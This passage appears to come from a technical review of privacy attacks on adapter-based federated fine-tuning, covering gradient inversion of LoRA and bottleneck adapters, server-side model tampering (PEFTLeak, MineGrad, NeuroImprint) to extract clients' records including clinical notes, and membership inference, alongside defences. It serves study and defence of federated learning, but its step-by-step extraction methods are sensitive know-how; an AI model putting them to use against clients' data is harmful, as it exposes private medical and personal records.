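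The rank limits what one module reveals in one update, but a server might get around this by combining modules and the many updates it receives in a long federation. The LoRA modules for two attention matrices in the same layer have the same inputs, so at rank 8 they give 16 rows between them. If a client trains on the same texts in every round, its tokens also enter the first layer as the same vectors each time, because the embeddings are frozen. Twenty-five rounds would then yield up to 400 rows, if the model changes enough between rounds for the new mixtures to differ from the old. Petrov and colleagues did not try this, and small differences between rounds might make the test too sensitive to rounding.

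### Bottleneck adapters and the bias term

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack bottleneck adapters with a method called UTR. These adapters have constant terms, or *biases*, which LoRA lacks. Take one neuron in the adapter's first layer, with weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $x$. If $\delta$ is the error signal at the neuron, the gradient for the weights is $\delta x$ and the gradient for the bias is $\delta$. Dividing one by the other gives the input exactly:

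$$\frac{\nabla_w F}{\nabla_b F} = \frac{\delta\, x}{\delta} = x$$

In the earlier LoRA example, the server received $(-0.75, -0.375)$ and could find only the direction of the input, because it lacked the factor $-0.375$. A bias would have supplied that factor, and dividing by it would have recovered the input, $(2, 1)$.

When several tokens activate the same neuron, the ratio is a weighted average of their vectors:

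$$\frac{\nabla_w F}{\nabla_b F} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i x_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}$$

Chen and colleagues write it as a plain sum, but the attack only needs some combination of the inputs. With the two inputs of the earlier example, the ratio is $(10, 1)$, which again matches neither input, so UTR uses the span test instead. Dividing a row by a number doesn't change the span, so for real batches the bias adds nothing and UTR's test is essentially DAGER's, applied to an adapter.

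In the first stage of the attack, the server tests every token in the vocabulary against an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer, and collects those that pass in an unordered "word bag". In the second stage, it assembles sentences from the bag and discards those that repeat a word, break grammar rules or make little sense. It then runs the remaining sentences through the frozen model and tests the resulting vectors against the span of the next adapter's gradient. In a test on GPT-2 with two sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics, the attack produced a bag of 17 tokens and then recovered both sentences word for word, including "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family."

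Chen and colleagues also used film-review texts from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives the range of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores over the three datasets:

| Texts in the batch | BERT | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8 | 100 | 99 to 100 | 100 |
| 16 and 32 | not tested | 99.4 to 100 | 100 |
| 64 and 128 | not tested | 100 on CoLA, 0 on the other two | 100 |

The failures on GPT-2 are what one would expect from the span test. Chen and colleagues prove that the server cannot recover more distinct tokens than the adapter's bottleneck has neurons. They set the bottleneck to half the model's width, which is 640 neurons for GPT-2 Large. Texts in SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes average about 20 words, so 32 texts contain roughly 640 words, some of them repeated, and 64 texts contain about 1,280.

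The perfect score on 128 CoLA sentences, which contain nearly 1,000 words in total, is harder to explain. A repeated word may count only once in the word bag, but in the second stage it enters the adapter as a different vector in each new context, and 640 neurons should not be enough. DAGER scored only 30.3 on the same number of CoLA sentences with the smaller GPT-2, whose full gradient has 768 dimensions. CoLA also deliberately includes ungrammatical sentences, some of which one would expect the grammar filter to reject. The server restored only 68% to 75% of sentences at batch size 32 in a separate test with different bottleneck sizes, although ROUGE-2 scores of 100 imply that nearly every sentence is right.

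The comparison with older attacks is also unreliable. The paper's scores for LAMP, and for DAGER on BERT, are identical to the ones Petrov and colleagues published for full fine-tuning, except that LAMP's results for BERT and GPT-2 are swapped. These scores don't show how those attacks perform against adapters.

Even if every score is right, the attack needs conditions that many federations won't meet. Most bottleneck adapters sit inside the Transformer layers, where the server has no fixed list of vectors to test. Some designs do place an adapter after the embedding layer, such as MAD-X, which adapts models to new languages. The bottleneck must also be wide. In BERT, a bottleneck half the model's width has 384 neurons and about 591,000 parameters per adapter, compared with about 50,000 parameters at a width of 32. The server must also have the exact gradient of a single batch. Chen and colleagues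 ran only the first two Transformer layers of each model, to fit on one graphics card, and did not cover LoRA or other methods.

#### Noise and pruning

Chen and colleagues tested two defences. One adds Gaussian noise to the gradient after limiting its norm to 1, and the other sets the smallest entries to zero. These are the approximate ROUGE-1 scores:

| Defence | BERT | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
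| Noise, multiplier 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, multiplier 1.5 | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Noise, multiplier 2.0 | under 2 | under 2 | 0 |
| Noise, multiplier 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Pruning 99% of entries | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Pruning 99.9% of entries | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |

These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives different ones. According to the text, the attack already drops below 2% at a multiplier of 1.0 and fails completely at 1.5.

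In this set-up the server adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients. This can protect clients from each other but not from the server, which has already received the gradients without noise. The results are only a guide to what would happen if the clients added the noise themselves.

Chen and colleagues conclude that enough noise to stop the attack makes the model unusable, because BERT's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.2% when they raised the noise multiplier from 0.0001 to 10. They don't report accuracy for multipliers between 1.5 and 3, where the attack stops working. Petrov and colleagues found a more favourable trade-off on GPT-2 with a single film excerpt. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 cut DAGER's ROUGE-1 score to 5.6, but the model's accuracy fell from over 87% to below 80% only when the standard deviation reached 0.001. A better attack might tolerate more noise,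 and Petrov and colleagues describe theirs as an initial attempt.

### Narrower adapters

*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) attacks adapters of more ordinary size. The server is passive, sees each client's gradient separately and doesn't need to know which adapter method the clients use. The attack combines gradient matching with the span test. The server adjusts a made-up input as in DLG, but with a penalty for moving outside the span of the client's gradient. It then works out the word order by trying each recovered token in each position and keeping the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's.

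They tested SLoRA, a federated version of LoRA, at rank 32, and FedAdapter, a federated version of bottleneck adapters, at width 32. The table shows ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of four texts, including clinical notes from the hospital dataset MIMIC-III:

| Model and data | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, CoLA | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
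| Llama-2-7B, CoLA | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |
| BERT, clinical notes | 66.9 / 53.2 | 53.6 / 42.4 | 40.1 / 32.1 |
| GPT-2, clinical notes | 88.1 / 81.8 | 66.1 / 62.7 | 54.1 / 46.7 |

Adapters reduce the leak considerably, but the server can still recover a good deal of text. Bottleneck adapters leaked less than LoRA in these tests but leaked the most in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

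If the scores for clinical notes hold up, they are the most worrying result for a hospital, but they are puzzling. The notes are up to 256 tokens long, so a batch of four can have 1,024 tokens, far more than a rank of 32 allows. Yet DAGER, which depends entirely on the span test, scored 54.1 on ROUGE-1 with GPT-2 and SLoRA. One possible explanation is that some attacks fell in the stage of standard federated training that SLoRA uses to find good starting values for its LoRA matrices, when the gradients would reveal more. Meerza and colleagues attacked at randomly chosen points in training and don't report whether this happened.

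Their theory doesn't cover this case either. They state that a client's inputs lie in the span of the gradient whenever the gradient has less than full rank. This is true if the rank is low because the batch has few tokens, but not if LoRA keeps it low, as the single row $(2, 1, 3)$ shows. Gradient matching may still succeed where the span test fails, because it uses the gradients of every layer together. The experiments support this but don't test it separately.

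ROUGE-1 also counts matches on common words such as "the" and "patient", which a server could guess without any update. Names and diagnoses matter more for privacy. In one sample reconstruction from MIMIC-III, the attack recovered most of a note about a newborn admitted to intensive care, including the surname with one letter missing. The paper does not link this sample to either adapter method.

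### When the server chooses a design that leaks

Images have no vocabulary to test, so attacks on image models still rely on matching gradients. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, studied ViT-Small, a Transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch like a token. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, an existing attack called GIAS often produced images with patches in the wrong places. GIAS searches only among images that a separate generator can produce, which keeps the results realistic but doesn't correct the patch positions.

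Badiya and colleagues had the server add trainable position parameters to the layers before training began. LoRA's gradients add up contributions from all the image patches, but each position parameter belongs to one place in the image, so its gradient contains the error signal from that place alone. On CIFAR-10, adding these parameters raised the reconstructions' PSNR, a logarithmic measure of image quality, by 10.14 dB, which means the mean squared error was about ten times smaller. The gain was 7.83 dB on photographs of faces and 11.74 dB on photographs of cars. The main tests used one image and one training step, and the attacker already had the label.

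They argue that this server is still honest-but-curious because the server always decides the architecture, and here it discloses the extra parameters and doesn't change how the clients train. The parameters add only 0.016% to the computation and make the model slightly better at its task, so a server might well include them for good reasons.

But the server in their attack adds the parameters to expose more of the image, which fits the usual definition of a malicious server. A client can't tell whether the server is malicious by inspecting the model, because an innocent server could send the same one. Nor can a client tell from an adapter placed after the embedding layer, as in Chen and colleagues' attack, or from a request for a high rank or small batches. Clients who trust the server to follow the protocol therefore also need a say in the design, or at least a way to check how much a proposed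 design reveals. Badiya and colleagues' result is strong evidence that LoRA doesn't protect images when the server can choose the architecture, but much weaker evidence about a server that uses a standard one.

### Whether the server gets the gradient it needs

Wang and Li, of the University of Toronto, object that these attacks start from a gradient that a real server would never see. Every published implementation they examined mistakenly computed the client's gradient in evaluation mode, which turns off *dropout*. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero, often 10% of them, and the server doesn't know which ones. With dropout on, LAMP recovered much less. Wang and Li add that clients normally use FedAvg and send the result of many training steps, not a single gradient. They conclude that the attacks pose "minimal threats" to large language models when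 clients train in the usual way.

They tested LAMP and extend their conclusion to all attacks that match gradients. DAGER works differently, so their experiments don't show what it can do, but dropout should affect it too. By default, GPT-2 and BERT apply dropout to the token vectors before the first layer, so a vector of 768 numbers would lose about 77 of them at random and no longer match its entry in the vocabulary. None of the papers on DAGER, UTR and FedSpy-LLM mentions dropout. This part of the objection still stands for GPT-2 and BERT, but not for models such as LLaMA, which have no dropout there by default.

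The argument is weaker for FedAvg. With plain gradient descent, the many local steps add up to one weighted sum of inputs. The first layer's inputs are the same at every step because the embeddings don't change, so the span test still applies. In deeper layers the test applies only approximately, because the inputs shift a little as the model learns.

Petrov and colleagues confirmed this on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. The client had 16 film excerpts and trained on them for 40 steps, ten passes in batches of four. DAGER scored 95.4 on ROUGE-1 after 40 steps and 96.0 after 80. A learning rate five times as high lowered the score to 84.2, because the inputs to deeper layers shifted more. Badiya and colleagues also report that their gains on images persist when clients take several steps on small batches.

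So taking many steps does little by itself to hide a client's data. Using many different records protects a client, because every new text adds vectors to the span. The 16 excerpts had about 340 words, well below GPT-2's width of 768. A hospital that trains on 600 discharge letters of 500 tokens each puts 300,000 tokens into one update, far too many for this test to work on any current model. A clinic with five short notes would have much less protection. Short rounds also occur outside the laboratory. For example, the drug companies that tuned OpenFold3 combined their models every ten steps.

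Adam may also protect clients, because its rescaling moves the total change out of the span. Petrov and colleagues' derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't show how well DAGER would work against a client that uses Adam and sends only its final parameters.

An experiment could settle much of this. Clients would tune a current open model with LoRA at rank 8 or 16, using Adam, dropout and several hundred local steps, while the server kept every update but left the design unchanged. The researchers would vary the number of records per client from five to several hundred and let the server pool updates across modules and rounds. They would then count the names, dates and diagnoses it recovered and compare the result with what it could guess from the base model alone. If the server recovers names from five records but not from five hundred, the risk is mainly to small clients and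 in short rounds. If it still recovers them from five hundred, neither a low rank nor a large dataset is enough protection.

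## What a server can recover if it tampers with the model it sends

A server that alters the model before sending it can keep a client's inputs from mixing during training, while a server that follows the protocol has to work with whatever mixture results. Clients have little protection because they train whatever they receive, often without checking either the base model, which they get once, or the new adapter they get every round. Although the base model stays frozen and the server gets nothing back from it, it determines what reaches the adapter.

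### Keeping the examples apart

In the earlier example with the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gave $(10, 1)$, which matched neither input. Suppose the server sends a neuron that is active only when the first entry is above 1. The input $(0, 1)$ does not activate this neuron and so adds nothing to its gradient. The same division now gives $(2, 1)$ exactly.

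Whenever only one input activates a neuron, this division gives that input, however large the batch.

The server doesn't know the private inputs, so it can't prepare a neuron for each one. It can send many neurons that compute the same score but cover different ranges of it, and use public data to make each range about equally likely. If $n$ records fall independently into $m$ ranges, the share with a range to themselves is

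$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n/m}$$

If records are equally likely to fall in any of 2,000 ranges, about 67% of them should be alone in their range when there are 800 records, and 37% when there are 2,000. The number of neurons limits the attack because it determines the number of ranges, and a small adapter has few neurons.

### Three attacks on adapters

PEFTLeak recovers images from bottleneck adapters (Sami, Sen and colleagues, *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2025). *MineGrad* attacks LoRA, with both text and images (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026). NeuroImprint attacks text (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

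| | PEFTLeak | MineGrad | NeuroImprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the server alters | Base model and bottleneck adapters | Base model and LoRA matrices | One adapter at the embedding layer |
| What it must know about the data | Statistics from similar public images | Nothing | Statistics from similar public texts |
| What it sees | One client's gradient | One client's gradient, or the sum over clients | The sum of the clients' updates after 16 local steps |
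| What it recovered | 86% of image patches from a batch of 32 | Nearly every token of single 16-token texts, about half or less from batches of 64 | 59% to 79% of a client's 800 records, with one lower result |
| Effect on the model | It stops being useful | It stops being useful | Little change in the one model tested |

#### PEFTLeak

The obstacle for PEFTLeak was that adapters are small, typically with 1 to 64 neurons in the bottleneck. Sami, Sen and colleagues therefore spread the attack across all the adapters in the model. They altered the frozen layers so that every adapter receives the image patches almost unchanged, and they assigned different positions and ranges to different adapters.

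One test of the attack used ViT-B/16, an image Transformer, with 64 neurons per adapter. The server recovered 110 of 128 patches from a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 images, and 72.6% of patches from a batch of 128. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the share of patches recovered fell from 90% at batch size 8 to 62.6% at batch size 64.

Narrower adapters only slowed the attack. With eight neurons, the server recovered one patch of a four-patch image in a single round. But it can send a differently altered adapter in each round, and after five rounds it had the whole image, assuming the client trained on the same image each time. Sami and colleagues conclude that clients should not treat a small adapter as a defence, and the evidence supports this conclusion for this kind of server.

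#### MineGrad

LoRA has no biases and normally no activation function between its two matrices, so the server can't separate tokens with thresholds. Each row of the gradient for $A$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and MineGrad instead alters the base model so that one weight in each row is much larger than the rest. This makes the row almost a multiple of a single token's vector. MineGrad also in effect swaps LoRA's usual starting values, so that $A$ is zero and $B$ is not. The first gradient for $A$ therefore already contains the inputs.

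A module of rank $r$ reveals up to $r$ tokens this way, and the server can recover more by using several layers. At rank 4, it recovered all 16 tokens of a short text from four layers. DAGER, which doesn't alter the model, did much worse on the same texts when the rank was below 16. Across five datasets, recovery was nearly perfect for three of the four language models, and the fourth, BERT-large, had ROUGE-L scores of 0.91 to 0.94. When the texts were 32 tokens long, the server recovered about 80% of the tokens it targeted.

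Larger batches are harder to recover because the server gets an average over all the texts at each position and has to work out which vocabulary entries went into it. It recovered over 97% of tokens from batches of 8 but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. The search also finds which words occur at a position but not which of them belong to the same text. The server might learn a set of possible surnames at position three, for example, which is still a leak but reveals much less than readable texts would.

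Sami and colleagues also tested defenses a client might use. Setting 99% of the gradient to zero had no effect on the attack. Randomly blocking 10% of the connections in the attention layers, a form of dropout, left 92% to 95% of tokens recoverable, and blocking 40% left about 60%. Clipping gradients to 1 defeated the attack. But if a client clips by scaling down the whole gradient, its direction stays the same, so a server that ignored its length might still identify the tokens.

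#### NeuroImprint

PEFTLeak and MineGrad were designed for a single training step, whereas Shi and colleagues aimed to recover records from a client that takes many steps with the Adam optimiser.

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

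and changes the parameter by $-\eta\, m_t / (\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each change therefore depends on all the earlier gradients, and Adam rescales it separately for every parameter. The server sees only the total after the last step. Many different sequences of gradients could have produced that total, so it can't recover any one of them.

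This protection disappears if a neuron receives a gradient only once. Both averages are zero until then, so $m$ is proportional to $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ to $|g|$, and their ratio depends only on the sign of $g$. Momentum keeps moving the neuron in later steps, but always in the same direction. By the end of training, each of the neuron's weights has changed by approximately

$$\Delta w = -c\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

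where $c$ is the same for all of them. The sizes are gone, but no other record has mixed in.

To get one update per neuron, Shi and colleagues use neurons that respond only to a narrow range of scores, whereas an ordinary neuron responds to every score above its threshold. Their adapter also joins all of a record's token vectors into one long input, so a single neuron can store a whole record.

The experiments covered BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B on news, encyclopedia questions, medical records and school mathematics, except for BERT on mathematics. Ten clients each had 800 records and made one pass through them in 16 steps of 50. The server had 2,000 memory neurons and recovered 59% to 79% of the target client's records, except for one result of 53%. If records fell into the ranges at random, 67% would be alone in their range, so these rates are about what one would expect.

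The recovery rates are a poor guide to how readable the recovered text was. With plain gradient descent, the recovered records had an average similarity to the originals of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 means the same meaning. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.93. For GPT-2, 65% of the mathematics problems count as recovered, although their average similarity was only 0.52. The abstract's phrase "high semantic fidelity" fits the results for plain gradient descent but not all of those for AdamW.

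Even the less accurate text can expose private medical details. In one medical example with AdamW, the server recovered the patient's age, diagnoses and drugs, though it replaced "and" with "argues" and garbled some dates. When Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 tidy up the text, it changed the time of death from 2:20 p.m. to 7:20 a.m. Losing the numbers' sizes may not hinder a better method much. In BERT, the adapter keeps 64 numbers per token, and their signs alone have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible patterns, far more than there are tokens in any vocabulary.

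The main results also depended on well-matched public data. Shi and colleagues set the ranges with 2,000 texts from the same dataset as the client's records. In six tests on GPT-2 with texts from a different dataset, recovery ranged from 25% to 74%. The results are mixed on whether texts from the same field work better than general ones, as they suggest. For one set of medical records, encyclopedia questions worked better than public medical questions.

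The adapter's storage size grows with the number of records it is used to recover. Recovering 2,000 records takes about 200 MB for Llama 3.2, which Shi and colleagues put at under 3% of the model's size. An adapter that large is still conspicuous, since the LoRA file that Hu, Shen and colleagues stored for the much larger GPT-3 was 35 MB.

##### Whether the model shows any sign of it

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered adapter does not affect the model's performance. The adapter adds the same number to every entry of a token's vector, and the normalisation that follows removes it by subtracting the average. In their tests on GPT-2, accuracy with and without the attack differed by about a percentage point or less.

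The proof that the adapter is invisible also implies that the attack should fail, because if the adapter's output has no effect on the loss, its error signal is zero and the neurons store nothing. The paper still reports recovery in its experiments, so some signal must get through, perhaps from rounding errors, but it does not explain this. Llama and Qwen2 use a normalisation that does not subtract the average, so a signal can reach the adapter, but the proof of invisibility no longer applies. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on GPT-2.

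##### The claim about secure aggregation

NeuroImprint gets around secure aggregation by sending the working version of the adapter to one target client and a version whose neurons almost never respond to the other clients. The memory neurons' part of the summed update then comes almost entirely from the target. Recovery hardly changed between 5 and 25 clients. MineGrad similarly sends the other clients matrices of zeros, and it worked equally well with 25 and 100 clients.

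Both methods leave the cryptography intact and work only if clients don't notice that they received different files. If all ten clients in the NeuroImprint test had the same adapter, their 8,000 records would share 2,000 ranges, and only about 2% of records would be alone in a range. Raising that share back to 67% would take 20,000 neurons and roughly 2 GB, and the server still wouldn't know which client each record came from. Secure aggregation is therefore much stronger when clients can confirm that they all received the same files.

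### What a client can check

The simplest way for a client to detect tampering is to check whether the model works. PEFTLeak makes the frozen layers do little more than pass the raw input along, and MineGrad makes the model predict the same class every time. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy on a client's own data drops sharply when the server sends a manipulated model, and proposes that clients monitor their loss and gradients. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that attacks by malicious servers are "inherently limited in practice" and that basic monitoring would often expose them. Badiya and colleagues consider PEFTLeak and MineGrad easier to detect than their own attack on images.

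Sami and colleagues reply that federated training often runs in the background, for instance on a phone charging overnight, and that the server needs only one round. The server may already have the data by the time anyone notices poor accuracy. This is a good reply for phones, but a hospital can test the model on public text before training it on any patient records, and a pretrained language model that does badly at everything should fail that test.

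NeuroImprint would probably pass such a test, so clients also have to inspect the adapter itself. Shi and colleagues say their attack leaves two traces, repeated rows of weights and unusual biases. They expect that an attacker could disguise these, but that doing so would weaken the attack somewhat.

Clients may protect themselves more reliably by refusing unusual model designs than by looking for suspicious parameter values. NeuroImprint needs an adapter at the embedding layer, a non-standard activation function and an input that joins all the tokens of a record. A client whose software accepts only ordinary LoRA modules could not run it. Shi and colleagues write that LoRA is unsuitable for the memory layer. The attack worked just as well when they used rank-8 LoRA in the rest of the model, but the altered adapter at the embedding layer was still not LoRA.

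A LoRA-only rule would not stop MineGrad, which needs an altered base model. To detect an altered base model, clients can download a public one from its original publisher and check that its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, matches the published hash. They can also generate the first adapter together from a shared random seed instead of accepting the server's. In later rounds, clients can compare hashes with each other to check whether the server sent them different versions. They would still need to inspect each new adapter, because matching hashes would not show that the server had computed the average honestly.

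#### TriShield

*TriShield* (Wei, 2026) combines inspection with two changes to the client's training. The client first resets adapter rows that are nearly constant or nearly identical to another row. It then runs a few practice steps on public text to fill Adam's running averages, so that a neuron's first real update no longer shows a clean sign. After training, it keeps only the part of its update that lies in directions typical of public examples. Wei reports that this reduces NeuroImprint's recovery to zero with almost no loss of accuracy.

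The evidence for this is thin. In the main test, Wei used GPT-2, 15 private texts and eight memory neurons planted in the rows of a LoRA module, where Shi and colleagues say their attack does not belong. A later test varied the number of private texts from 8 to 1,024. Recovery fell from 100% to zero each time, but the test still used only eight planted neurons. The results for large datasets are projections. Wei also credits Shi and colleagues with baseline recovery rates for the SST-2 dataset and the Llama-Guard-3-1B model, but their experiments include neither.

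The check for identical rows should catch NeuroImprint as published, because its memory neurons all share one set of weights, but the check for constant rows would miss it because those weights are random numbers. Filling Adam's averages would help little, because a public text changes the averages only for the memory neuron it activates. Wei's 32 public texts could therefore protect at most 32 of the 2,000 neurons.

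The final step is also less certain than Wei's theorems suggest, because they assume that everything useful lies in the retained directions and that the private records lie outside them. An experiment would need to establish both. In the main test, the client kept about 12% of its gradient, and training accuracy fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. That is a difference of one text out of 15, too small a sample to show whether the step does harm. When Wei kept 14 directions instead of about three, one disguised version of the attack got through in four of its eight neurons.

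### When a server might do this

A company that writes the software on its users' phones does not need such an attack, because the software could copy the data directly. The threat is more relevant to clients that run their own code, or open-source code they have checked, but accept models from someone else, as hospitals and drug companies in a federation often do.

The operator of such a server would usually have a contract and a reputation to lose. Tampering also leaves evidence, because each client has a copy of the altered file, while only analysing updates leaves none. If a consortium archived every model it received and had an outsider inspect a sample, the attack would be risky for an established operator. These deterrents are weaker against a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls the server for a day, and one round may be enough for the attack. A client that assumes the server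 is honest is therefore also relying on the server's security.

Clients who receive a proxy model have a harder time checking that their data is safe. The owner has altered the base model and keeps the original secret to protect it, so clients have no published hash to compare against. FedBiOT's server also sends new emulator parameters every round, which gives it repeated chances to tamper. Because a proxy is supposed to perform worse than the full model, poor results don't clearly indicate tampering.

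## Identifying and extracting training records from shared adapters

An attacker can learn about training records without reconstructing them from gradients. Someone who already has a patient's letter may only want to know whether a certain clinic trained on it, and if the clinic treats HIV, finding that it did reveals a diagnosis. Other attackers prompt the adapted model and look for training text in its output. Fellow clients and outsiders can try both attacks, because neither requires a client's separate update.

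### How a membership test works

To test a record $x$, the attacker computes a *membership score* $S(x)$, chooses a threshold $\tau$, and concludes that the record was in the training data if $S(x) > \tau$. The simplest score is the negative of the model's loss on the record, since loss is usually lower on text the model was trained on.

The weakness of this score is that some texts are easy for any language model. A routine letter full of standard phrases has a low loss whether or not the clinic trained on it. The attacker can correct for this with the base model, which has never seen the clinic's data, by measuring how much the adapter lowers the loss:

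$$S(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\, \text{base}) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, \text{base with adapter})$$

Suppose the attacker has two letters and gets these losses:

| Letter | In the training data? | Loss, base model | Loss with adapter | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine check-up | No | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Rare disease | Yes | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

An attacker who looked only at the adapter's loss would pick the wrong letter, because its loss is lower (1.6 against 2.4). A threshold of 0.8 on the drop in loss classifies both letters correctly. The routine letter's loss also fell, because the adapter improved on medical letters in general, so the threshold has to be higher than that improvement.

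A public base model is easy to get, and people who publish an adapter normally name its base model because the adapter is useless without it. Keeping the base model secret makes this comparison harder for outsiders, but not for a server that the model's owner runs.

### LoRA-Leak

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen membership attacks on LoRA adapters. Ten already existed, and the other five add a comparison with the base model. Some use the loss or the size of the gradient, and others measure how the loss changes when the attacker rewords the text or adds noise to the model. The most successful, Min-K%++, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and adjusts each probability for how the model's predictions were spread at that point.

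The attacker in these tests has a finished, published adapter and its base model, but knows nothing about the training data or settings. Ran and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 records, then tested 512 training records and 512 others. The table shows the AUC for Llama-2-7B, first without the base model and then with it:

| Attack | News articles | Chatbot conversations | Medical exam questions |
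| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

The best scores were lower for the smaller models, at 0.643 to 0.721 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.546 to 0.603 for GPT-2 XL. Using the base model as a reference helped in most cases, though it slightly weakened Min-K%++ on GPT-2 XL for two of the three datasets. The base model was also generally a better reference than a second model that the attacker had tuned on similar news, which takes more work to produce.

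An AUC of 0.775 is well above guessing, but it doesn't let an attacker identify individuals reliably. If the scores of training records and other records followed bell curves of the same width, an attacker who accepted false alarms on 1% of other records would find about 10% of the training records. If 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, the attacker would correctly identify about 10 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. The attacker would do better with a shorter list of likely people. Ran and colleagues report only the AUC, so the actual share of training records found at a low false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

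#### What raises and lowers the score

Longer training made the largest difference. After ten passes over the data, the best AUC approached 1, especially for Llama-2. By then the models had overfitted, so an operator watching the validation loss would have stopped sooner. A client with very few records may overfit much earlier.

The position of the adapter also mattered. Ran and colleagues attached LoRA to different matrices of Llama-2 and adjusted the rank to keep the number of trained parameters roughly equal. These are the best scores on the news articles:

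| Matrices with a LoRA module | Rank | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 4 | 0.765 |
| Feed-forward "up" matrix only | 18 | 0.692 |
| Attention query, key and value matrices only | 11 | 0.597 |
| Feed-forward "down" matrix only | 18 | 0.585 |

The adapter with the lowest rank leaked the most, so a low rank gives little assurance of privacy if modules are attached throughout the model. Leaving out the feed-forward "up" and "gate" matrices lowered the AUC on medical questions from 0.775 to 0.654, but also made the model moderately worse at answering them.

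Very small sets of parameters did leak less. On the news articles, the best AUC was 0.546 with prompt tuning, which trained 82,000 parameters, and 0.551 with IA3, which trained 1.5 million. LoRA trained about 10 million. This agrees with Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's finding that LoRA usually leaked less than full fine-tuning. But parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the four adapters in the table are about the same size.

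Dropout protected the training records with the least harm to the model's predictions. At a dropout rate of 95% in the adapter, the attack's AUC on news fell from 0.764 to 0.610, and the model predicted new text just as well. On medical questions, the AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.691, and the model's predictions got slightly worse.

One failed attack is weak evidence that an adapter is safe from membership inference. In Ran and colleagues' tests on the chatbot data, the plain loss test scored 0.530, barely better than guessing, while the best attack on the same adapter scored 0.721. Some earlier researchers had concluded that LoRA was safe from membership inference, but according to Ran and colleagues, one such study, *Last One Standing* (2023), had tried only a single attack.

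### Testing a record against a client's gradient

A server that sees each client's gradient has more information than an outsider. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called ProjRes ("projection residual") that uses this gradient. It applies the span test from gradient inversion, but the server only has to check a record it already has.

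The server first runs the record through the model to get the vector $f$ that would enter the adapter. It then finds $\Pi f$, the closest vector to $f$ in the span of the gradient's rows, and adds up the absolute differences between the two:

$$r = \left\| f - \Pi f \right\|_1$$

A record that the client used should have a residual $r$ close to zero. Deng and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.01. In the earlier span test example, the client's two tokens, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, both have a residual of zero. The vector $(1, 1, 1)$ was not in the client's text. The closest vector in the span is $(2/3, 2/3, 4/3)$, so the residual is $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1$.

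A server that has a complete record can compute the record's vectors at any depth, which makes its task much easier than searching for unknown text, as DAGER does. ProjRes had an AUC of 1.000 on the short sentences of CoLA wherever Deng and colleagues placed a single adapter in BERT's 12 layers. But the record must match exactly, so a server that knows a patient's name and diagnosis but not the wording of the letter can't use the test.

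The main experiments used 30 clients, batches of 16 texts, and bottleneck adapters half as wide as the model. On CoLA and SST, the AUC was 1.000 for all four models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-14B. It was 0.880 to 0.940 on Yelp tips and 0.731 to 0.867 on IMDB film reviews, which are much longer. None of the seven older attacks scored above 0.75 on any dataset.

#### The limit on the number of vectors

Deng and colleagues prove that the attack works fully only if the number of vectors $p$ that enter the module satisfies

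$$p \le \min(n - 1,\; m)$$

where $n$ is the model's width and $m$ the number of neurons in the module. With more vectors than this, a training record may still be closer to the span than other texts are, which would explain why the scores on IMDB are above guessing. For LoRA, $m$ is the rank. Their LoRA module for Qwen2.5-14B had 2,560 neurons, while most people use a rank between 4 and 64. At rank 8 the limit would be eight vectors, so the near-perfect scores tell us little about ordinary LoRA.

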